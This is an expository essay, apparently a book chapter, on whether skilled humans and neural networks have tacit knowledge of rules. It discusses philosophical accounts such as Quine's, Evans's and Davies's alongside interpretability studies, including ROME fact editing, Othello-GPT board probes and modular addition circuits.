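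Even if intellectualists are right, skilled people need not represent anything explicitly in the tokened sense, because intellectualism is about what people know, not how their brains store it. Some intellectualists adopt an undemanding account of belief, on which a fielder believes that a certain method catches balls if she is disposed to act in ways that would get her what she wants, assuming the method works. She could meet that condition without any sentence in her head, and even while describing her own method wrongly. Intellectualism implies claim 1, that understanding requires explicit representation, only when combined with something like Fodor's theory of thought.

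The best-known experimental evidence against intellectualism comes from amnesia. Surgeons removed the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue from both sides of patient H.M.'s brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror. His improvement did not come from remembering facts about the earlier trials. Intellectualists point out that someone had to tell him what the task was each time before he could begin, so his performance also drew on factual knowledge.

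### Learning a grammar without noticing

People with intact memories may also learn more than they notice. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber tested this with artificial grammars, which he intended as a laboratory counterpart to language. Such a grammar determines which strings of letters are allowed. One simpler than Reber's might allow only strings that start with T and end with S, or start with V and end with X, with one or more Ps in between. TPPS and VPX would be grammatical, but TPPX would not.

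Arthur Reber asked participants to memorise grammatical strings without telling them that the strings followed rules. He then told them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They got about 79 per cent right, against 50 per cent for guessing, though they could say little about the rules. Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues recount in *Implicit Learning* that the participants seemed to have become sensitive to the statistical structure of the strings without being aware of it. Arthur Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar.

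Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, argued that people could judge whether strings were grammatical using conscious but fragmentary knowledge of letter pairs. In the invented grammar, anyone who remembers which pairs occurred can reject TPSP, because no grammatical string contains SP. The same person would wrongly accept TPPX, because TP, PP and PX are all familiar. We may therefore learn more from which strings people get wrong than from their overall score. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, also found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how well they classified whole strings.

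David Shanks and Mark St. John turned such findings into a general criticism in 1994. They argued that a test of awareness must cover the information people actually used and be sensitive enough to detect everything they are conscious of. If Reber's participants relied on letter pairs, they would truthfully deny knowing any rules, although they might have named the pairs if someone had asked. An open question may also miss some conscious knowledge, because people tend to leave out whatever they aren't sure of. Shanks and St. John reviewed experiments on several kinds of learning and concluded that none had satisfactorily established that people learn unconsciously.

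Whether people seem to have knowledge they can't put into words depends heavily on the test. According to *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, researchers who find unconscious knowledge, such as Arthur Reber, typically ask people to recall what they learned in their own words. Their critics use tests that are more like recognition. But someone can pick out a familiar pair of letters because it feels right, without knowing why, so passing a recognition test isn't quite the same as reporting what you know. If the critics are right, though, Reber's participants had items in memory that they could have described if asked the right question, which makes them a poor model for a network with no readable rules.

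Blindsight is harder to explain this way. Patients with damage to the visual cortex report that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when experimenters ask them to guess, they can often tell whether something is there. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who could reach quite accurately for objects in his blind area and distinguish an X from an O if the letters were large enough. He was surprised by how well he had done, because he thought he had been guessing.

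Sceptics suspect that such patients have some faint conscious vision. A cautious patient with a faint impression may answer "no" when asked "Did you see anything?" and still choose correctly between X and O when forced to pick one. On either interpretation, some state of D.B.'s brain differed between an X and an O and influenced his answers. He could use this information to guess, but not for the ordinary purposes of sight, such as noticing unprompted that there was a letter in front of him.

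### A minute of instruction

Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, before spending money on feed. A professional chick sexer opens the chick's vent, looks for about half a second at a bead of tissue the size of a pinhead, and can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that these experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

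Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the experts see. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in a set of photographs. In these areas, they noticed that the male beads were convex and the female ones flat or concave. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

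They then showed 18 photographs, nine of each sex, to students and academics with no experience of the task, who got an average of 60.5 per cent right. One group spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look. It described males as round, like a ball or watermelon, and females as pointed, like an upside-down pine tree, or flattish. This group then scored 84 per cent on the same pictures in a new order. A group that repeated the test without the sheet went from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals, who had worked full time for an average of 24 years, scored 72 per cent.

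The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The professionals had never worked from pictures, and with a live chick they could press on the bead to make its shape clearer. Many of the photographs also showed rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals scored 84 per cent and the instructed novices 90 per cent.

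After instruction, the novices tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals, which suggests that both groups relied on the shape of the bead. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the pictures was 0.21 before instruction and 0.82 afterwards. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in one group's scores that the other's predicts, which rose from 4 to 67 per cent.

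The professionals may not have had the rule in their heads. All five misjudged a picture of one female whose bead looks convex from the camera's angle, but that picture could mislead anyone who goes by shape, whether or not they follow a rule. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds and having experts check the results. They spoke of memorising "types", and one of them counted 45 for each sex. They took about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and several years to master the rarest types. Biederman and Shiffrar think the professionals probably recognise the rare types by matching them to remembered examples.

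Despite their reputation, the sexers could put some of their skill into words. They said they were looking for the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But they had no short statement of where to look and what to compare, and psychologists who had puzzled over the published pictures for years hadn't found one either. Even so, a simple rule could capture much of the skill.

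### From working skill to stated knowledge

Biederman and Shiffrar turned other people's skill into a statement. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that children's minds do something similar for themselves. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992) she argued that children often master a task first and only then re-encode what they have learned, in forms that other parts of the mind can use. She called the process representational redescription and distinguished four levels:

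- At the implicit level, the knowledge is part of a procedure that runs as a whole. A beginner at the piano may be able to play a piece from the start but not from the middle.
- At the first explicit level, the mind has re-encoded parts of the procedure and can compare and recombine them, but the child is not conscious of them.
- At the second, the child is conscious of the knowledge but can't yet put it into words.
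- At the third, the child can state it.

Her best-known evidence comes from a 1974 study with Bärbel Inhelder, in which children between about four and nine balanced blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks had a hidden weight at one end and balanced well away from the middle. The youngest children managed most of them by moving each block until it felt right. Children of about six did worse because they placed every block at its midpoint. When a weighted one fell, they often said it couldn't balance. The oldest children took the weight into account and succeeded.

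The six-year-olds could presumably still feel what the younger children felt. Karmiloff-Smith inferred that they had formed a new representation, roughly that things balance in the middle, which overrode what they could feel. They applied it consistently even when they couldn't explain it. In her terms, it had become explicit to the child's mind before the child could report it.

The evidence for the intermediate levels is indirect. A six-year-old might have re-encoded an earlier skill, or might have picked up the idea from handling ordinary symmetrical objects. Karmiloff-Smith acknowledged that researchers had hardly studied knowledge that is conscious but not yet verbal. Still, her theory gives defenders of explicit representation a better argument than simply demanding a verbal report. Re-encoding helps because the child can then use the knowledge in ways the original procedure did not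 allow, such as forming a theory of balance and eventually correcting it. Some of this benefit can come before the child can put the knowledge into words.

### What a missing report leaves open

Reporting something takes more than representing it. In *The Many Problems of Representation*, Dienes and Perner consider a person who sees the word "butter" for a tiny fraction of a second. A representation of butter may become active in the person's mind without any explicit representation that the word in front of them has that meaning, or that they have just seen it. If asked what they saw, they may sincerely answer "nothing".

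People can often do something well without being able to report what they rely on. Speakers of English form questions correctly without needing to be able to say how. The same was true of H.M., who had amnesia and learned to trace a star in a mirror, and D.B., who had blindsight and could tell an X from an O. People also sometimes give sincere but mistaken explanations of what they do. Whether understanding, as opposed to competence, requires the ability to explain is a separate question.

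The human cases give much less support to the idea that skill is possible without any explicit representation. People may fail to report something because they lack the words, because introspection can't reach it, because the experimenter asked the wrong question, or because there is no explicit representation to report. They could answer "I don't know" in any of these cases. Only the last explanation would make human skill a precedent for a network without explicitly represented rules, and for most of the human cases nobody has yet shown that this explanation is right.

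## Do neural networks meet the philosophers' conditions for tacit knowledge?

Even if English speakers have an unconscious rule for forming questions, linguists can often write several sets of rules that produce the same sentences, and speakers can't say which set is theirs. The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what would make one set the right one. Anyone who credits a neural network with tacit knowledge of a rule has to answer the same question.

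### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine imagined two schools in Denmark. Boys at one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and boys at the other learn it from the streamlined grammar of the linguist Otto Jespersen. Suppose both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Quine thought a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, so in his view neither grammar guides native speakers, though both fit their speech.

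Chomsky's tacit rules fall between fitting and guiding. Quine didn't rule them out, but he asked what would count as evidence for them. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another into A and BC. Collecting more sentences can't settle which is right, since both grammars generate the same sentences. Asking native speakers doesn't help either, because the linguists don't yet know what the question means. Quine suggested looking at other dispositions, such as which ways of transforming a sentence speakers accept.

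A neural network's behaviour can also fit more than one rule. If a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, its behaviour may fit both a rule about pointy and floppy ears and a rule about slitted and round pupils. Budding notes that a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would separate the two. Researchers found a network that recognised horses by a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training set. New pictures can expose such a rule because it gives the wrong answer for some of them. But Quine's two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so testing outputs could not separate them.

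### Looking for a common cause

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed matching the rules to the causes of behaviour. He imagined a language with a hundred sentences, each made of one of ten names and one of ten predicates. The name *a* stands for John and the predicate *F* means bald, so *Fa* means that John is bald. We could describe this language with a hundred rules, one per sentence, or with twenty-one rules, one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. Each sentence has the same meaning under both descriptions.

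The descriptions fit a healthy adult's speech equally well, but they imply different things about the speaker's brain and so predict different patterns of learning and loss. If a single state underlies the speaker's grasp of *a*, damage to that state should affect all ten sentences containing *a*. A speaker with a hundred separate states could lose *Fa* and keep the other nine. A speaker with shared states who has learned *Fa* and *Gb* should also understand *Fb* and *Ga* without further teaching.

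Martin Davies developed this idea into three conditions that a network must meet before we can credit it with tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires the network's inputs and outputs to represent something. Budding thinks language models meet this condition easily, since their inputs and outputs are words. Describing the inputs by their meaning also reveals patterns among them. For example, the correct completions of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" depend on the same fact.

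*Causal systematicity* requires the processing inside the network to mirror such a pattern. Davies asks whether the system has a component that acts as a "causal common factor" in all the cases that share the pattern. In one possible network, a single mechanism leads from every prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location to "Paris". Another network might have memorised each prompt separately, with a different mechanism for each. Suppose a researcher alters whatever leads from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Paris" so that it leads to "Berlin" instead:

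| Prompt | Answer before, in both networks | After, with one shared cause | After, with separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, go to | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The city with the Eiffel Tower is | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré Coeur is in | Paris | Paris | Paris |

The intervention reveals a difference between the networks that their original answers did not show. Davies answers Quine by appealing to this kind of difference. On his account, a rule guides a system, even one that can't state the rule, when a single internal cause produces all the behaviour the rule covers.

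A network can be systematic in some respects and not in others. For example, it might have one mechanism for the Eiffel Tower's location and an unrelated one for its height. It would meet the condition for each fact but have no common mechanism for everything it can say about the tower.

*Syntactic structure* concerns how an input reaches the right mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical properties of the network's input states, not to grammar. A vending machine can't detect a coin's value, but it treats all coins of one value alike because they share a size and weight, which it can detect. Davies holds that inputs with a similar meaning must likewise share some property that determines how the network processes them. In Budding's imaginary network, this property could be a pattern of activation that occurs with every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and with no others.

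### Coffee in a cup and coffee on a tree

Davies concluded that networks with distributed representations fail the condition of syntactic structure. In such a network, each item is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The pattern for an item changes with its context.

Smolensky, in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), explained this with an example that Pylyshyn had suggested in a debate. Subtracting a network's representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee should leave its representation of coffee. If the units stand for simple features, the remainder might include a brown liquid with a flat top, a brown liquid touching porcelain, heat and a burnt smell. These features represent coffee in a cup rather than coffee in general. Doing the same with a can, a tree or a man gives a different remainder each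 time, since coffee on a tree, for example, is presumably not liquid.

No single pattern therefore occurs whenever coffee is involved. On Davies's account, different causal processes may then handle different inputs about coffee, and without a common cause, the network has no tacit knowledge of any rule about coffee.

Smolensky drew a different conclusion from his example. The coffee patterns have a family resemblance, and what they have in common leads the network to process them similarly. He thought this approximate match plays much the same role as the exact match between two copies of a symbol in a conventional program.

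According to *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the standard view of neural networks, due to Smolensky, is that a system of rules describes an idealised subset of a network's behaviour. On this view, the network has no knowledge of the rules, even tacit knowledge, that produces this behaviour. In Quine's terms, the rules roughly fit the network's behaviour but don't guide it.

If no single common cause produces a distributed network's answers about coffee, Davies's verdict puts the network in the same class as the look-up table, with its separate entries. This is odd because the network, unlike the table, can often answer new questions, and a test for tacit knowledge ought to be able to distinguish the two.

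### Structured symbols and separate beliefs

Davies's argument was part of a wider dispute in the 1980s and 1990s over connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), defended the older view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, whose parts are themselves symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A traveller with a phrase book, by contrast, could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the difference by supposing that the two thoughts about John consist of the same parts arranged differently.

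A network need not have such parts. It might have one unit for John as the one who loves and another for John as the one who is loved, with the two no more closely related than any other pair of units. Such a network could have the first unit without the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, although the brain might use a network to run a system of structured symbols.

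Today's fluent language models don't refute this argument, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks could produce virtually any pattern of outputs from inputs. They would ask why a model's abilities come in such regular groups. If researchers found structured symbols inside the model, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that it had learned to implement the older kind of system. A model that was reliably systematic without them would be a much more serious problem for their argument.

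Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that connectionism threatens the everyday idea of belief. We ordinarily treat beliefs as separate. Someone can learn that fish lay eggs without changing any other belief, and can take an umbrella because of a belief about rain rather than one about sunburn. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* explains that the argument relies on "propositional modularity", the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete states, each with a meaning and a causal role.

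Their example was a small network that judged whether propositions such as "Dogs have fur" were true. The network used the same weights for every proposition, so no part of it seemed to be the belief that dogs have fur. Stich later summarized their claim as saying that certain connectionist models of belief are incompatible with the common-sense conception of belief. If human memory works as these models do, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

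One reply is that the lack of easily identifiable symbols doesn't show that a network lacks separate states. In the terms used earlier, a state may be tokened without being readable. It could be a pattern of activation that nobody would notice by looking at individual weights. If researchers could change one fact in a network without changing the others, that would be some evidence for a separate state.

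### Is being nearby enough?

Budding argues that Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge are too strict. A language model begins by converting words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which tend to be similar for words with similar meanings. She therefore replaces Davies's identical shared property with nearness. On her version, it is enough that the model maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby regions of the embedding space and that this leads it to process them through a shared mechanism.

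The original condition may already hold for some inputs. In a standard transformer, the design behind current language models, the token "coffee" has the same initial embedding in every sentence, and context changes it only in later layers. All prompts containing the word therefore share an identical property at the start. Budding's version matters more for prompts that refer to the same thing in different words, and for the later layers, where Smolensky's point about context applies.

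Nearness alone cannot answer Quine, because it is a matter of degree, whereas a coin either has the right weight or doesn't. One input can be near a second, and the second near a third, while the first and third are far apart. Something has to determine where the group ends, and in a network the later layers do this. They can treat nearby points differently and distant points alike. In the exclusive-or function, for example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) require the same answer, although each is closer to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which require the opposite answer, than to the other.

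Causal systematicity therefore has to provide most of the answer to Quine, and nearness helps explain how a network achieves it. If changing one mechanism changes the answers to all prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location and to no others, the network hasn't memorised those answers separately, however it recognises the prompts.

Real results are less clear-cut. Suppose an intervention changes the answers to 90 per cent of prompts about the Eiffel Tower and 10 per cent of those about other monuments in Paris. A rule about the tower would fit this pattern fairly well, but so might a slightly broader rule about Parisian landmarks. Quine's problem would then remain on a smaller scale, because we would have to choose between a few similar rules instead of every rule that fits the outputs. The result would still rule out explanations that predict very different effects, such as a hundred separate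 memories.

Davies's original condition may also be easier to meet than he thought. Two activation patterns can differ overall and still have the same strength along one direction, and researchers have found features of this kind in current models. If every input about coffee activated the same feature, the network would have the shared property Davies required.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who tried to locate and then change facts stored in a language model. Budding discusses GPT-J, which is very old by the standards of the field. Like other transformers, it is a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier words, and the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) separately processes the numbers that represent each word.

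Meng and colleagues looked for the facts with a method they called causal tracing:

1. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and recorded its activations.
2. They ran it again but corrupted the activations, so that it no longer answered "Paris".
3. They restored the original activations in one place after another and noted where this brought "Paris" back.

The MLPs in the middle layers were especially important. Meng and colleagues suggested that they work as a memory of keys and values. The pattern for "Eiffel Tower" is the key, *k*, and the MLP outputs a value, *v*, that represents properties of the tower such as its location. If *W* is the table of weights that turns keys into values, then *Wk* = *v*.

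To move the tower to Rome, we need a new value *v*\* that leads the model to answer "Rome", and new weights that produce *v*\* from *k*. The simplest formula for the new weights is:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *v*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Here *k*ᵀ is the key written as a row instead of a column, so *k*ᵀ*k* is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives *v* + (*v*\* − *v*), which is *v*\*, as intended. For any other key *q*, the result is:

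*W*′*q* = *Wq* + (*v*\* − *v*)(*k*ᵀ*q*) / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The last fraction measures how much *q* overlaps with *k*. If a paraphrase produces a key with an overlap of 0.95, its value changes by 95 per cent as much as the original value did. The value for an unrelated monument, whose key has an overlap of 0.05, changes by only 5 per cent as much. Meng and colleagues' method, rank-one model editing (ROME), refines this formula to disturb other stored facts less.

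The formula gives some support to Budding's weakened condition. One change at this point in the network can affect keys together even if they aren't identical, because the effect grows with their overlap.

Meng and colleagues measured whether an edit generalised to paraphrases and whether it left unrelated facts unchanged. They reported high but imperfect scores on both. Budding describes an edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and wrote that people walking there pass the Brandenburg Gate. She concludes that the edited part of the MLP works as a kind of causal common factor, and calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. Distributed representation remains a difficulty, because the same units take part in several computations and an edit to one fact can damage others.

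### What later tests found

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the tracing, then edited the model both where tracing had located the fact and elsewhere. The edits worked about equally well, so tracing was a poor guide to where to edit.

Budding explains the result by suggesting that facts may be spread over several layers, some duplicating the work of others, so that tracing finds only part of the common factor. Davies's condition doesn't require the factor to be in one place. But the result also weakens the inference that a fact was originally stored wherever an edit succeeds in changing it. An edit can insert new information at a point that all the prompts pass through, even if the old fact was never stored there, so its success shows only that the prompts' paths meet at that point.

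Deleting something is a better test of what was there. In the experiment on capital cities described earlier, deleting or swapping a country's group of features changed the model's answers as expected. This is good evidence that the answers share a cause, at least for simple prompts. But the experiment concerns the activations for a particular input, so it doesn't show where in the weights the model stores the fact.

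Asking about the consequences of an edited fact is a harder test than paraphrasing the question. If Britain has a new prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" must change as well. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE, a set of questions that require a model to combine an edited fact with others. Models edited with the methods of the time usually repeated the new fact correctly but failed badly on the questions that depended on it. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested what they called ripple effects in the same year and also found that edits failed to produce consistent changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the methods that changed the weights.

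That last result suggests that the models could draw at least some of the consequences when they were given the new fact as a premise. When the same fact was in the weights, they answered direct questions correctly but didn't combine it as readily with other facts. Crude editing may be partly responsible, since a fact that a model learns in ordinary training may have many more connections than one that researchers insert into a single layer. Failed edits therefore don't show that the model's original knowledge was equally isolated.

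The difference affects whether "knowledge" is the right word. Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief because a belief can serve many purposes, whereas tacit knowledge of grammar is used only for language. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can use that belief to book a train, win a quiz or correct a map. If an edit changes a model's answers to paraphrases of a question but not its answers about what follows from the edited fact, the result is closer to Evans's tacit knowledge than to a belief. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge in Davies's sense justifies any stronger claim about what models know.

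In her November 2025 doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding assessed two methods that use interventions. She found convincing evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge in current language models, though she called this evidence preliminary.

### Would the knowledge still be tacit?

Budding separates two senses of "tacit" to explain how knowledge can still be called tacit even if researchers find a common factor and work out what it means. Suppose a network has learned to match verbs to their subjects, and researchers need special tools to find out where and how it does so. The rule is tacit in an *epistemic* sense because nobody can identify it without such tools, but it is explicit in a *metaphysical* sense because an interpretable encoding of it exists. Knowledge is tacit in the metaphysical sense only if the structures that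 guide behaviour cannot be described in terms of meaning, even in principle.

Most of the evidence from editing and tracing concerns the epistemic sense. It shows that something was hard for investigators to find, so it can't serve as an example of skill without any explicit representation. Budding adds that the metaphysical sense also depends partly on the observer, because technical terms may describe a structure that everyday words can't.

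### Does the word "representation" add anything?

In *Tacit representation and its problems*, Ramsey (2007) objects to the whole idea of tacit representation. He says it rests on a close link between what a system is disposed to do and what it supposedly represents without making it explicit. He rejects this, as he rejects the idea that a part of the brain represents whatever reliably activates it. He thinks such parts may relay signals, but calling them representations explains nothing further.

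It is not obvious what we add to an explanation of a neural network by saying that its weights represent a fact. An engineer with enough time could trace how the weights turn "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "Paris" without mentioning representation. Similarly, a locksmith who knows the positions of a lock's pins can explain everything the lock does, including why it opens for only one shape of key, without saying that it tacitly represents that shape.

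The best reply is that describing the network by what it represents lets us predict things we wouldn't expect from a list of its weights. Two models may have entirely different weights, so we learn little about one from a complete list of the other's. If each has a common factor for the location of the Eiffel Tower, we can predict that changing it will affect that model's answers to questions about the location, however we word them. We could calculate the same predictions from the weights one prompt at a time, but we wouldn't see what the affected prompts have in common. Budding supports this approach with James Woodward's theory that causes are what we could manipulate to change their effects, and with Rosa Cao's criteria for when a pattern of activity counts as a representation that explains something.

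The strength of this reply depends on how much we can predict by attributing content. Saying that a lock represents its key lets us predict only which key will open it. If changing a network's information about the Eiffel Tower also changed its directions, travel plans and answers about neighbouring streets to match, we would have good reason to describe that information by its content. We would have a weaker reason if the change carried over only to paraphrases, and in the 2023 tests changes carried over much less to consequences.

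Ramsey could also accept the evidence for common causes and reject only the word "representation". Davies requires a network's inputs and outputs to have meanings. He does not require this of the mechanism that connects them, and Budding follows him on this point. A network could therefore meet all three conditions through an internal cause that represents nothing. Cummins would describe such a network as executing a rule.

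## Where have researchers found explicit variables and rules inside networks?

It is easiest to judge whether the causes inside a network represent anything when the network is small and its subject is completely known. For a board game or arithmetic, researchers can work out beforehand what a network would need to track, look for it in the activations, and alter it to see how the network's behavior changes. In several such networks they have found variables, such as the owner of a disc on a board, that a linear probe can extract. These findings don't show that the networks also contain explicit rules.

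### The board inside a list of moves

Two players play Othello on a 64-square board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A disc can flip many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

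In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. Each move was a single token naming a square, such as C5, and the network was trained only to predict the next token. Nobody gave it the rules, a picture of the board or even the fact that C4 is below B4. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training. They also trained a version without the games that open with C5, about a quarter of the total. Its predictions were still illegal in only 0.02 per cent of cases, so memorised games can't explain the result.

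They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent error rate on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the worry that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board in this result. Li and colleagues had partly answered it with an intervention. They adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square, let the network finish, and checked whether its predictions fit the altered board. If that board allowed ten moves, they took the network's ten highest-ranked moves and counted an error for each illegal move included and each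 legal move left out. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The average also fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can produce, where a network that had learned only which moves tend to follow which would have had no basis for its predictions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe could extract the board when they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for black, white and empty.

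The exclusive-or function explains the difference. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is about to move. A linear probe can't combine these two facts, just as it couldn't combine *a* and *b* in the earlier example, but it can still recognise empty squares. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) later retested Othello-GPT on positions in which about 46 per cent of the squares were empty. A probe that recognised these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right 46 + 54/2 = 73 per cent of the time, and Garg's linear colour probe scored 74 per cent.

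As a baseline, Garg also tested a simple model that recorded who had placed the disc on each square but never flipped any. It was right about 80 per cent of the time. The linear colour probe was less accurate than that, so its result is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6 per cent, which is 92 per cent of the way from the baseline to perfect accuracy.

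Because the variable is a direction in activation space, simple addition is enough to change it. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the "mine" direction for its square to the activations at every layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

The owner of a square is therefore explicit in the usable sense, and the interventions show that later layers do use it. It is also tokened, if a direction counts as a distinct state, but it isn't reportable, because the network can output only moves. Whether it is readable depends on what the investigator looks for. Li and colleagues examined the same network and concluded that the representation was nonlinear, because they looked for the colours that people see on the board.

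Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron that represents the square of the distance between them. An investigator looking for the distance would call the representation nonlinear, but the squared distance may be the more natural variable for the task because the force depends on it.

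The network relies on more than its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could extract the complete board. Changing the board representation still changed its predictions late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits operate in parallel.

### Later work on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the Othello board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

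In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. To change the network's representation of a square in this game, the researchers used a direction that a probe had learned from ordinary Othello. This worked almost as well as using the direction from the game's own probe, so the network had not built a separate board for each game.

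Chawla and colleagues also compared another pair of games with identical rules but scrambled tokens, so that the token for one square in the first game stood for a different square in the second. The directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. After the best possible rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98, while random directions aligned by the same method reached only 0.68. So the two boards had nearly the same internal geometry, but rotated. The representation evidently encodes positions in the game rather than the tokens that stand for them.

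The 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states, also have parts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, recovered them from a smaller set of components: a list of numbers for each square, a list for each colour, and a table of weights that binds a square to a colour. "C4 is mine" then shares one component with "C4 is yours" and another with "D5 is mine". This network appears to have the kind of reusable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued a network need not have, although a board with three possible states per square is a far simpler domain than human thought.

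### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. Each number was an arbitrary token, so the input did not show that 6 comes after 5.

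The trained network places the numbers on circles. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, it represents *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle *x* = 2π*ka*/*p*, where *p* is 113. It does the same for *b*, with the angle *y* = 2π*kb*/*p*. To add the numbers, it adds the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

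It then gives every candidate answer *c* from 0 to *p* − 1 a score. With *z* = 2π*kc*/*p*, the score is:

cos(*x* + *y*) cos *z* + sin(*x* + *y*) sin *z* = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

This score is highest for the right answer. A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of full turns, which here means that *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) is a multiple of *p*. Since *p* is prime and *k* is between 1 and *p* − 1, *p* doesn't divide *k*, so it must divide *a* + *b* − *c*. The only candidate that satisfies this condition is the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by *p*.

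Take *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and *p* = 7. The ordinary sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. These are the scores for two frequencies:

| Candidate *c* | 9 − *c* | Score for *k* = 1 | Score for *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
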